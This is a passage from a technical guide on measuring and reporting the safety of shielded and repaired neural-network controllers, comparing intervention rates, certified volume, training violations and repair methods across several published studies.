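|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs without the shield | Repeat the runs from the same starting states with the shield off | The safety of the learned controller alone |
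| Intervention rate | Divide the number of replaced actions by the number of control steps | How often the shield takes over |
| Size of the changes | Average the difference between proposed and executed actions over all interventions | How far the shield departs from the controller's choice |
| Task reward | Measure it with the shield, without it, and for the backup controller alone | The cost of the shield and the benefit of the network |
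| Delay per step | Time the slowest step on the hardware that the machine will use | How much of the safety margin the shield's own computing uses up |
| Violations during training | Count from the first action on the system, including data collection | The harm done before the finished controller existed |

The intervention rate depends on the length of the run. Without a shield, the cruise controller that never brakes would collide 0.84 seconds after starting with a gap of 100.5 m. The shield prevents the collision by replacing 12 of the first 15 actions, a rate of 80%. It doesn't intervene again, so the rate falls to 6% over 200 steps and 1.2% over 1,000. Testers should therefore state the run length and the number of runs with at least one intervention.

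That number also helps check the shield. In a simulation without random disturbances, runs from the same start with and without the shield are identical until the shield first intervenes. If a run is unsafe without the shield and the shield never intervenes in it, the shield has missed a danger. If 60 runs are unsafe without the shield and it intervenes in 80, including all 60, it acted unnecessarily in 20.

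An intervention can be a small correction or a complete reversal. In the earlier example, a car is 16 m behind the lead car and closing at 50 m/s. To avoid a collision, the controller has to brake at about 28 m/s² or more for one step and fully after that. If it proposes 25 m/s², a shield that picks the mildest safe action changes the braking by 3 m/s², while one that always brakes fully changes it by 75 m/s². Each change counts as one intervention. For actions without a numerical scale, such as "turn left", the tester can list each proposed action with the action that replaced it. The main results tables of the four studies below don't include the size of the changes.

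### Failures and interventions in 15 tasks

A 2019 study by Zhu and colleagues, which used a simple verified program as the backup controller, is an early example of reporting several of these figures together. They simulated each of 15 tasks for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or 5 million decisions per task. In seven tasks, the network had no failures without the shield and the shield never intervened, so the lack of failures was due to the network alone. In the other eight, the shield prevented every failure.

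| Task | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Interventions per failure | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3.2% |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 1.0 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 1.1 | 9.7% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 1.8 | 8.7% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 3.9 | 4.7% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 27 | 6.1% |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 38 | 5.6% |
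| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 253 | 21.3% |

A network can be unsafe even if its shield rarely intervenes. For the pendulum, the shield replaced only 0.0013% of actions, but without the shield the network failed 60 times in 1,000 runs.

A shield can intervene many times per failure because the network keeps proposing unsafe actions or because the shield overrides safe ones. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to intervene several times before the cars reached states that the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues found that all these interventions took place in unsafe states. For the oscillator, only 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision, so roughly 24,000 were unnecessary. They attribute the unnecessary interventions to the design of their backup program, which put avoiding unsafe states ahead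 of imitating the network.

The study also compared the shielded network with the backup program alone. Because the backup program is already safe, readers need this comparison to judge whether the network is worth having. For the cart and pole, the shielded network needed an average of 681 steps to reach a steady state, and the backup program alone needed 1,913. The shielded network was faster in all 15 tasks.

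Reducing unnecessary interventions can require more computing time. In a separate test with far more interventions, Zhu and colleagues described the invariant set with more complex polynomials, which let the shield permit more actions. For the self-driving car, interventions fell by 4%, but the added running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the pendulum, interventions fell by 24%, and the added running time rose from 7.8% to 8.8%.

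### Why certified volume does not predict interventions

Verification-guided shields stay off in regions where a verifier has certified the controller. Results from robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, show that a larger certified region does not necessarily mean fewer interventions.

A foundation model is far too large for current verifiers, so *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the controller into two parts. The large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also reads safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. The verifier analyses only the small network, but it covers every list of numbers the large model could send, so a mistake by the large model cannot invalidate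 the result.

The verifier works by sampling. The target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume was unsafe, so "certified" means less here than it would in a sound proof. In the table, "success" means the robot reached its goal.

| Task | Certified volume | Violations without the shield | Intervention rate | Success without the shield | Success with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
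| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.09% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, ready-made model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Corsi and colleagues found no violations in any task with the shield. They tested 100 episodes and averaged over three random seeds. Even if that makes 300 episodes per task, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%, not far below the 1.3% the custom model had without a shield.

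Of the two indoor controllers, the ready-made model had the larger certified region, yet the shield intervened nine times as often on it as on the other. A larger certified volume therefore does not always mean fewer interventions. The shield also lowered the ready-made model's success rate by 11.9 percentage points, a large loss for preventing violations in 2.7% of episodes.

The reason is that volume counts every possible input equally, while a robot visits some inputs often and others never. The intervention rate is the product of two shares:

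intervention rate = share of steps in the uncertified region × share of those steps with an unsafe proposal

Suppose one controller has 20% of its input volume uncertified but spends 1% of its steps there. If it proposes an unsafe action in a tenth of those steps, the shield intervenes in 0.1% of all steps. A second controller has 10% of its input volume uncertified but spends 10% of its steps there. If it also proposes an unsafe action in a tenth of those steps, the shield intervenes in 1% of all steps.

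Much of the volume may also be safe for almost any controller. The outdoor robot moves in a 16 m square, and the rules forbid driving towards an edge less than 2 m away. A controller that always drives forward would obey these rules in 87.5% of the volume (all combinations of position and heading), more than the 82.7% certified for the trained controller. Yet a robot that always drives forward would head straight for the edge and depend on the shield there.

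Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the shield can reduce reward, and use it to explain the small losses in performance. The limit is the product of the run length, the uncertified fraction of the volume, the largest possible return and a factor of at least 1 that measures how unevenly the robot visits its inputs. For the custom indoor model, with runs of up to 500 steps and 21.1% of the volume uncertified, the limit is at least 105 times the largest possible return, which is too loose to explain why the measured loss was small.

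They then ran a version of the indoor task on a real robot, for 18 episodes with the shield and 18 without. The robot reached its goal in 11 episodes in each condition, but it collided in five episodes without the shield and in none with it. The certified volume was 77.1%, close to the 78.9% in simulation, but the shield intervened at 7.8% of steps instead of 0.12%. Part of the difference may come from the task, since the real robot had no overhead image of the room.

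### When the backup controller does all the work

In an extreme case, the shield replaces every action, and the safety record reflects only the backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) reports such a case among ten simulated tasks. The shield predicts motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. It permits an action if the backup controller could then return the system to an invariant set with high probability. At the end of training, the shielded controllers were safe in every test run of all ten tasks.

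In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward without falling. The shield replaced the learned controller's action at every step, or at nearly every step according to the paper's appendix. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright and a bonus for moving forward. It scored exactly 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, so it evidently stood almost still. An untrained network behind the same shield would presumably have scored the same.

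Goodall traces the constant interventions to the invariant set, which was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of motion. From almost every state, the shield could not confirm that the backup controller would return the robot to the set. The set was also not proven to be invariant. Goodall tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs, and even if none of them leaves the set, up to about 1.2% of runs could still do so. The safety theorem assumes that the set is invariant, so it does not establish safety for this task.

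Shields with the same perfect safety record can differ greatly in reward, and a table that reports only safety would not show how much reward each one gives up. In a version of the cart-and-pole task that also rewards moving the cart, Goodall's shielded controller earned an average of 30.7 points. Two earlier shields, MPS and DMPS, earned 43.2 and 65.1, although they had the advantage of exact equations of motion and no noise. CPO, a training method that uses no shield, earned 152.0 and was safe in 98.0% of runs.

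Delay can also make a shield with a perfect safety record unusable. Goodall lists 1.65 seconds to select an action in the cart-and-pole task with a lookahead of 20 steps, and 6.5 seconds with 100 steps. The cart-and-pole controller in the 2026 verification competition acts every 0.02 seconds. A real pole would fall while the shield was computing, although a simulator can pause until it finishes.

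### Violations during training

A shield can also protect a system while the controller is still learning, but if the shield's model has to be learned too, the shield is least reliable at the start. Goodall's method deals with this in a loop:

1. It collects some random experience and fits a first model.
2. At each step on the system, the shield uses the current model to check the proposed action.
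3. The controller trains on imagined runs inside the model, without a shield, so it can try dangerous actions there without harm.
4. New data from the system improve the model, and the loop continues.

Early in training, the model was inaccurate and the system entered unsafe states. Goodall shows these violations in learning curves but gives no total. The perfect safety figures in the results table describe the end of training, so they leave out the early violations. This omission may not matter for a system that trains only in simulation, but if the system learns on a real machine, the report should give the number of unsafe episodes since the first random action and the step at which the last one occurred.

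A controller trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. Goodall also tested the learned controller with the shield off after each update and found that, even at the end of training, the controller could still cause accidents that the shield had been preventing.

### A comparison with certificate repair

A developer can sometimes repair the controller instead of relying on a permanent shield. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a repair method with DMPS, one of the two earlier shields in Goodall's comparison, when new obstacles appear after deployment. The repair method starts with a controller that has a barrier certificate. It recomputes the certificate only in a box around each new obstacle, changes the controller there if necessary, and checks that the old and new certificates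 fit together where trajectories enter and leave the box.

The experiments used four small control tasks, each with one, two or three new obstacles, for 12 settings in total. Each method ran 200 times per setting. The repaired controllers succeeded in every run. The shield succeeded in every run in ten settings, and in 97% and 99% of runs in the other two. In tasks B1 and B2, the shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times per setting.

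The table shows five of the settings. The repair times cover the repair itself, and the shield times cover all of the shield's checks and interventions over 200 runs. The last column, calculated from these times, gives the number of runs after which the shield has taken more time than the repair.

| Task and number of obstacles | Success with the shield | Interventions | Repair time (s) | Shield time (s) | Runs until repair is cheaper |
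|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, three | 97% | 1,354 | 95.7 | 573.2 | 34 |
| B2, one | 100% | 241 | 50.1 | 102.0 | 99 |
| B2, three | 99% | 389 | 115.4 | 158.6 | 146 |
| Mountain car, three | 100% | 2,360 | 379.3 | 1,010.0 | 76 |
| Pendulum, three | 100% | 5,789 | 1,101.5 | 1,841.0 | 120 |

Over all 12 settings, the shield failed in 8 of 2,400 runs and the repaired controllers failed in none. If the methods were equally reliable, the chance of all eight failures occurring with the shield would be 1 in 256, so the difference is probably real.

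A shield keeps the system out of the unsafe set as long as its assumptions hold, so any collision means that an assumption failed. Lv and colleagues do not explain the eight failures. A new obstacle may have appeared so close that no action could avoid it, or the backup controller may have been unable to steer between three obstacles. Some of the failed runs may also have been safe, because the paper reports "success" and a run could fail by never reaching its goal. The same type of shield had a perfect safety record in Goodall's ten tasks, so the failures may be specific to Lv's settings.

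The comparison favors repair in two ways. First, a repair takes the same time however often the system runs, while a shield adds time to every run. Over 200 runs, repair took less time in all 12 settings, but over 100 runs the shield would have taken less in six. Second, the comparison does not address what protects the system during the repair. The first repair took 50 seconds for B2 and more than 15 minutes for the pendulum. A shield can respond as soon as the sensors detect an obstacle, so a developer could use one until the repair is complete.

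Lv and colleagues limit their conclusion to obstacles that stay in place and say they do not claim "uniform superiority over shielding". A repair might finish too late to help with an obstacle that soon disappears. They also report the number of interventions without the number of control steps, so readers cannot compare the intervention rates with those in the other studies.

### Two controllers with zero unsafe runs

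This invented example applies all six figures to the cruise control task. Two developers each test a controller with its own shield in 1,000 runs of 200 steps, using the same starting states. Both shields keep a small safety margin, so they sometimes intervene when the controller alone would have stayed safe.

| Figure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs with the shield | 0 | 0 |
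| Unsafe runs without the shield | 3 | 410 |
| Runs with at least one intervention | 12 | 620 |
| Intervention rate | 0.03% | 6.2% |
| Average change to the acceleration | 10 m/s² | 90 m/s² |
| Average reward per step, out of 10 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Longest delay per step | 1 ms | 40 ms |
| Collisions during training | 1,900 | 0 |

Controller A learned to brake by colliding in a simulator. Controller B trained behind a shield that always braked in time, so B never learned to brake. B's shield also needs more room, because a car closing at 40 m/s gets 1.6 m closer to the lead car during its 40 ms delay, compared with 4 cm during A's delay.

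If a fault disabled the shield in one run in 1,000, regardless of the traffic, controller A would collide in about 3 runs per million and controller B in about 410. But a developer who had to train on a real car could not accept the 1,900 collisions A had during training, and might choose B's training method even though B depends on the shield.

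## Compare methods on equal terms

Controllers A and B had the same task, starting states and run length, so only the controllers and their shields can explain the differences in their figures. Published results are rarely this well matched, so readers should check seven conditions before comparing two methods.

| Must be the same | Details to check |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations of motion, time between readings, limits on actions, disturbances |
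| Initial set | Its boundaries, and whether it includes states that no controller could save |
| Unsafe set | Its definition, and whether it applies between readings |
| Horizon | Seconds as well as steps |
| Sampling protocol | Number of runs and choice of starting states |
| Prior knowledge | Anything a method received beyond the task, such as a formula for the losing set |
| Verifier | Program, version, time limit and hardware |

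Testers should run all controllers from the same starting states, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs are unsafe under one controller and 20 of 1,000 under another. If each controller had different starting states, the 95% intervals are 2.0% to 4.3% and 1.2% to 3.1%, so the difference may be chance. Now suppose both controllers ran from the same 1,000 states, and the second was unsafe only where the first was too. Their results then differ for ten states, and the second controller was the safe one in all ten. If the two were equally safe, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 500 comparisons.

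### Two tasks called cruise control

Methods that report results on "adaptive cruise control" may have solved different problems. The benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe for the ARCH-COMP competition has little in common with Kresse and colleagues' task of the same name.

| | ARCH-COMP | Kresse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed and acceleration of both cars | Gap and relative velocity |
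| Lead car | Brakes at about 2 m/s² | Drives at constant speed |
| Response to an action | Acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second | Immediate |
| Starting gap | 79 to 100 m | Up to 100 m |
| Starting speeds | Lead car faster by 1.8 to 2.2 m/s | Following car faster, by up to about 141 m/s |
| Requirement | Gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the following car's speed | Gap above 0 |
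| Time covered | 5 seconds | All time |

The ARCH-COMP requirement is easy to meet because it covers only 5 seconds, even though it demands a much larger gap. At 30 m/s the following car has to stay 52 m back, whereas Kresse and colleagues would accept half a metre. Suppose the following car ignores the lead car and holds its speed at 30.2 m/s while the lead car brakes. In the worst case, the gap starts at 79 m and is still about 67 m after 5 seconds. The required gap is 52.3 m, so a sound verifier could prove this controller safe. If the lead car kept braking, the following car would break the requirement after about 6.6 seconds and hit the lead car after about 10.

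In the other task, the same behaviour would cause a collision from every starting state, because the following car always starts out closing on the car ahead. All four competition tools verified the ARCH-COMP controller, but this does not show how it would perform on Kresse and colleagues' task.

The competition matches several of the seven conditions. Its organisers ran all the tools on the same hardware and published the code. They also state that they do not aim to rank the tools, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them.

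### How ReachECO repairs a controller

Kresse and colleagues compare their repair program, ReachECO, with several rivals on their cruise control task. Most repair methods retrain the controller on examples of its failures, which can introduce new failures elsewhere and may never finish. ReachECO instead uses the failed proof to find which earlier actions to change:

1. It runs forward reachability until a box fails, either because its motion touches the unsafe set or because it leads into states that the program already knows to be losing.
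2. It looks for a different action that would keep the failing box safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for two safe steps, then three, and so on.
3. When it finds safe continuations, it records which actions would work in which cells. A solver then chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the records, staying close to the original controller.
4. It changes those cells and resumes verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

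The earlier car that coasted once and then braked fully shows why the program has to check earlier readings. The last reading before the collision is at 1.0 seconds, when no other action helps. The program works backward and finds no action that helps until it reaches the first reading, ten steps earlier, where braking at once lets the car survive the next eleven steps. It then changes that one cell from coasting to full braking and leaves the later actions alone.

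Two failures can require different actions in the same cell. If the solver cannot satisfy both, the program goes further back to look for an earlier repair. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the initial set without finding one.

Without guidance, the third step could require searching 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, action sequences when there are 11 possible actions and the search is 11 steps deep. ReachECO shortens the search by recording losing states as it finds them. If every action from a box leads entirely into known losing states, the box is losing too, and the program doesn't need to search from it again.

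Kresse and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps, using starting gaps of up to 30 m. The times are averages over five controllers and include repair and verification.

| What ReachECO could use | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| The unsafe set only | 163 |
| Losing states recorded during the search | 29 |
| A partial losing set computed beforehand | 11 |
| Recorded losing states, with full braking as the only repair action | 5 |
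| The exact braking boundary | 3 |

The same program on the same task was about 54 times faster with the exact boundary than without any knowledge of losing states. A table that ranks methods by speed could therefore reflect how much their users already knew about the task.

With starting gaps of up to 100 m, the five controllers collided in 12.2% to 33.4% of 1,000 runs before repair. After a repair that used the braking boundary, none of them collided in 1,000 runs, and the verifier certified all five as safe for all time. Average reward on this task rose from 2,434 to 3,861 points because the repaired controllers no longer lost points for collisions.

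### The rival methods

Three of the rivals need to know the braking boundary:

- **BBReach with retraining** adapts a 2022 method by Yang and colleagues. The reachability program BBReach finds states from which the controller fails at the next step. The controller then trains on those states with full braking as the correct answer, mixed with safe examples of its original behaviour, until it passes.
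- **NCubeV with retraining** does the same with the control-envelope verifier of Teuber and colleagues. (Their own paper calls the tool N3V.)
- **NCubeV with REASSURE** leaves the original network in place. REASSURE, which Fu and Li introduced in 2022, adds small patch networks that correct the output only around the regions where the verifier found violations.

STLGym (Hamilton et al., 2022) continues reinforcement learning with a new reward that measures how well a run satisfies the safety requirement. It does not need the boundary. Here the reward at each step was the smallest gap so far, divided by 100 m. The rewards for a miss by 10 cm and a collision by 10 cm therefore differ by only 0.002 per step, which provides little training signal for learning the exact boundary.

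In the table, "circuit" means one of Kresse and colleagues' cell-based controllers, which consist of small lookup tables, and "ReLU" means an ordinary neural network. The last column shows their figures converted from the controller's scale, on which 1 means full braking.

| Method | Controller | Boundary given | Verdict | Time (s) | States with a changed action | Average change over all states (m/s²) |
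|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | Verified | 2 | 8.2% | 3.6 |
| BBReach with retraining | Circuit | Yes | Verified | 25 | 96.9% | 32.4 |
| NCubeV with retraining | ReLU | Yes | Verified | 1,760 | 47.8% | 3.6 |
| NCubeV with REASSURE | ReLU | Yes | Unknown | 88 | 1.2% | 0.3 |
| ReachECO, braking only | Circuit | No | Verified | 19 | 12.6% | 5.7 |
| STLGym | ReLU | No | Violated | 47 | 41.4% | 15.1 |

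### Reading the comparison critically

The two methods without a certificate lack one for different reasons. Kresse and colleagues mark REASSURE with a question mark because NCubeV does not support the structure of the patched network, which may be safe. They could have simulated the network, but they list no collision count for it. They give STLGym a cross, although nobody ran a verifier on its controllers. They saved ten versions of the controller during each of five training runs, and every version collided in simulation from some start near the braking boundary. Those collisions are real counterexamples within the model, so "violated" is the right verdict.

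The column on prior knowledge is hard to interpret because training restrictions and starting points can also give a method hints. ReachECO, in the fifth row, did not receive the boundary, but it could only repair actions by replacing them with full braking. This restriction is a strong hint because full braking is always the safest action on this task. STLGym received a weaker hint, since 10% of its training runs started just inside the boundary. A method with neither hint might have done worse than both.

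Comparing the two ReachECO rows also does not isolate the value of the boundary. The version given the boundary also had 11 available actions, while the other had only one. Either difference could explain why the second version changed more states.

The methods also started from different controllers. The original ReLU network collided in 12.7% of 1,000 runs, while the five circuits averaged 24.6%. REASSURE therefore had less to repair, which Kresse and colleagues acknowledge partly explains its small changes. They tested REASSURE on only one network, so its figures do not show how much results vary between controllers.

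The share of states changed includes every state where the output differs by more than one millionth, or 0.0001 m/s² of acceleration. Retraining adjusts settings that affect the whole network, so it can change the output imperceptibly in a large share of states, while a local patch leaves most outputs exactly as they were.

Kresse and colleagues write that ReachECO changes behaviour less than the two retraining methods, but its average change is 3.6 m/s², the same as NCubeV's. ReachECO makes fewer but larger changes, at about 44 m/s² per changed state, compared with about 7.5 m/s² for retraining with NCubeV. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants to preserve most actions exactly or avoid abrupt differences.

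Percentages also depend on which states the tester counts. When the boundary was known, ReachECO changed an average of 91 cells per controller. This is 1.4% of the full grid of 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells, but the table gives 8.2%. That percentage must therefore refer to a smaller region, which Kresse and colleagues do not specify. For their docking task, they divide by the whole grid, so the percentages for the two tasks are not comparable.

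**Times.** The figures cover different work:

| Method | Work included in the time |
|---|---|
| ReachECO, both versions | Repair and verification, with reachability on a graphics processor |
| BBReach with retraining | Repeated verification over 50 steps, retraining, and a final check by ReachECO's verifier |
| NCubeV with retraining | Repeated verification against the envelope, and retraining |
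| NCubeV with REASSURE | Repair only |
| STLGym | 200,000 further training steps, with no verification |

None of these times includes deriving the braking boundary or proving the envelope. That takes a few lines of algebra for cruise control, but it could take far longer than everything in the table for a system without a known boundary. NCubeV may also have proved a broader claim than ReachECO, because its method covers a whole invariant set, while ReachECO started from boxes that cover about 96% of the safe states.

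Repair sizes are also hard to compare because the methods report them in different units. ReachECO added an average of 129 lookup tables when the boundary was known, about a tenth of the original circuit. REASSURE added 2,350 numerical settings. A lookup table stores 64 bits, so the ReachECO patch needs about 1 kilobyte. At 32 bits per number, the REASSURE patch needs about 9 kilobytes. Comparing kilobytes is fairer than comparing 129 with 2,350, but it still leaves out the arithmetic that REASSURE needs at every step.

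The best-matched pair is ReachECO and BBReach with retraining. Both repaired the same type of controller, were given the boundary and had to pass the same final verifier. ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of states, while BBReach with retraining took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%. But Kresse and colleagues chose the competing method's training settings themselves. Half of every training batch trained the controller to brake fully, which may have made it brake more than necessary in other states too. A retraining specialist might have found settings that changed the controller less.

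The table also omits an obvious alternative, a runtime shield that enforces the braking boundary. It would need no repair time and would leave every safe action unchanged. ReachECO avoids the shield's calculations at run time, but the comparison does not measure this benefit.

### Comparing safeguards during training

A separate line of work compares safeguards that act while the controller learns and afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2023) divides them into three types. The earlier example of a car that must brake at 28 m/s² or more, but whose controller proposes 25, shows how they differ.

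| Type | What the safeguard does | Braking in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action masking | Lets the controller choose only among safe actions | The controller's choice between 28 and 100 m/s² |
| Action replacement | Substitutes some safe action for an unsafe one | For example, 100 m/s² |
| Action projection | Substitutes the closest safe action | 28 m/s² |

A count of unsafe trajectories cannot rank these safeguards, or any other shields, so a benchmark has to compare how well the controllers learn. Krasowski found that replacement performed best on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, even though it is comparatively simple to build. Deducting reward whenever the safeguard intervened improved training further. Two tasks are too few to show which safeguard works best on other systems, and Krasowski recommends choosing one according to the safety requirement,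 the learning algorithm and the type of action.

Projection can hinder learning, although it might be expected to do better because it changes the controller's action as little as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse one reason, which they call action aliasing. In the example, the safeguard turns proposals of 0, 10 and 25 m/s² into the same 28 m/s². All three earn the same reward, so the controller gets no signal that 25 was nearly right.

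How much this matters depends on where the developer puts the projection. If it is part of the controller, the training program calculates how a small change in the proposal would affect the reward. Proposals of 25 and 26 m/s² both become 28, so the calculated effect is zero and the controller learns nothing from that step. (With several action variables, only the part of the signal perpendicular to the safety boundary disappears.) If the projection is part of the simulated environment, a second network, the critic, estimates the reward for each proposal, and its estimates may still indicate a useful direction for changing the proposal.

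Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether or not the projection is part of the controller, so any difference in results comes from training. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the controller. With suitable remedies, however, this design matched or outperformed the other across a range of tasks. A study that applied remedies to only one design could have found either one better.

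The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. At 0.1 points per m/s², the three proposals would lose 2.8, 1.8 and 0.3 points, which steers the controller towards 28. A fixed penalty would deduct the same amount from each, so it would not steer the controller towards any of them. Markgraf and Althoff found in 2023 that controllers trained with proportional penalties often did better than those with fixed penalties or none, and Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on real quadrotors. A fair comparison should use the same kind of penalty for every method and report the task reward before deducting it.

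Some other methods avoid projection by moving an unsafe action to a point well inside the safe set, while Stolz and colleagues (2024) draw actions directly from that set. These methods need a description of the set's shape, such as its centre or boundary, so a comparison should list that as prior knowledge. Projection also requires an assumption about the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues assume that it is convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right breaks this assumption, because the average of the two steering angles would take it into the obstacle.

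### A reporting template

To let others compare its results, a report should first state everything that applies to all of them. The entries below are for controller A from the earlier invented example, with more invented figures added where necessary to fill in the template.

| Item | Controller A |
|---|---|
| Controller | Neural network; the only one trained |
| Dynamics | Cruise control equations; action held for 0.1 seconds; lead car at constant speed; exact sensors |
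| Initial set | Boxes covering 96% of the safe states with gaps up to 100 m |
| Unsafe set | Gap of 0 or less at any moment, including between readings |
| Prior knowledge | Braking boundary, used for the initial set and the shield but not for training |
| Collisions during training | 1,900, all in simulation |

The results then go into three columns. The first two concern the controller alone, and the third concerns the controller and its shield together.

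| | Sampled | Proved | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 1,000, drawn evenly from the initial set | The whole initial set | The same 1,000 |
| Horizon | 200 steps (20 seconds) | 200 steps (20 seconds) | 200 steps in simulation; all time in the shield's proof |
| Result | 3 unsafe runs | 98.5% of the volume verified, 0.5% violated, 1.0% unknown | 0 unsafe runs |
| 95% interval for unsafe runs | 0.06% to 0.87% | Not applicable | 0 to 0.37% |
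| Interventions | None possible | None possible | 60 of 200,000 steps, in 12 runs; average change 10 m/s² |
| Average reward per step, out of 10 | 9.6 | Not applicable | 9.6 |
| Software checks | Simulator computes the smallest gap between readings | Verifier rejected two claims that were false by design | Shield replaced every unsafe test action |
| Computing time | 2 minutes | 40 minutes on one graphics processor | At most 1 millisecond per step |

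The columns measure different things, so the tester should not merge them into one figure such as "98.5% verified, 0 unsafe runs". The zero comes from runs with the shield, and the controller collided three times without it. The tester can still check the columns against each other. The starting states were drawn evenly, so if the verifier is sound, at most 1.5% of starts can be unsafe, and all three collisions must have begun in regions marked violated or unknown. A collision from a verified region would mean there is an error in the verifier or the simulator.

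To add a second controller, the tester fills in another copy of the results table. If the tester also has to change the dynamics, initial set or unsafe set, the two controllers were solving different tasks. Where a result does not exist, the tester should write "not tested" in the cell rather than leave the cell out.
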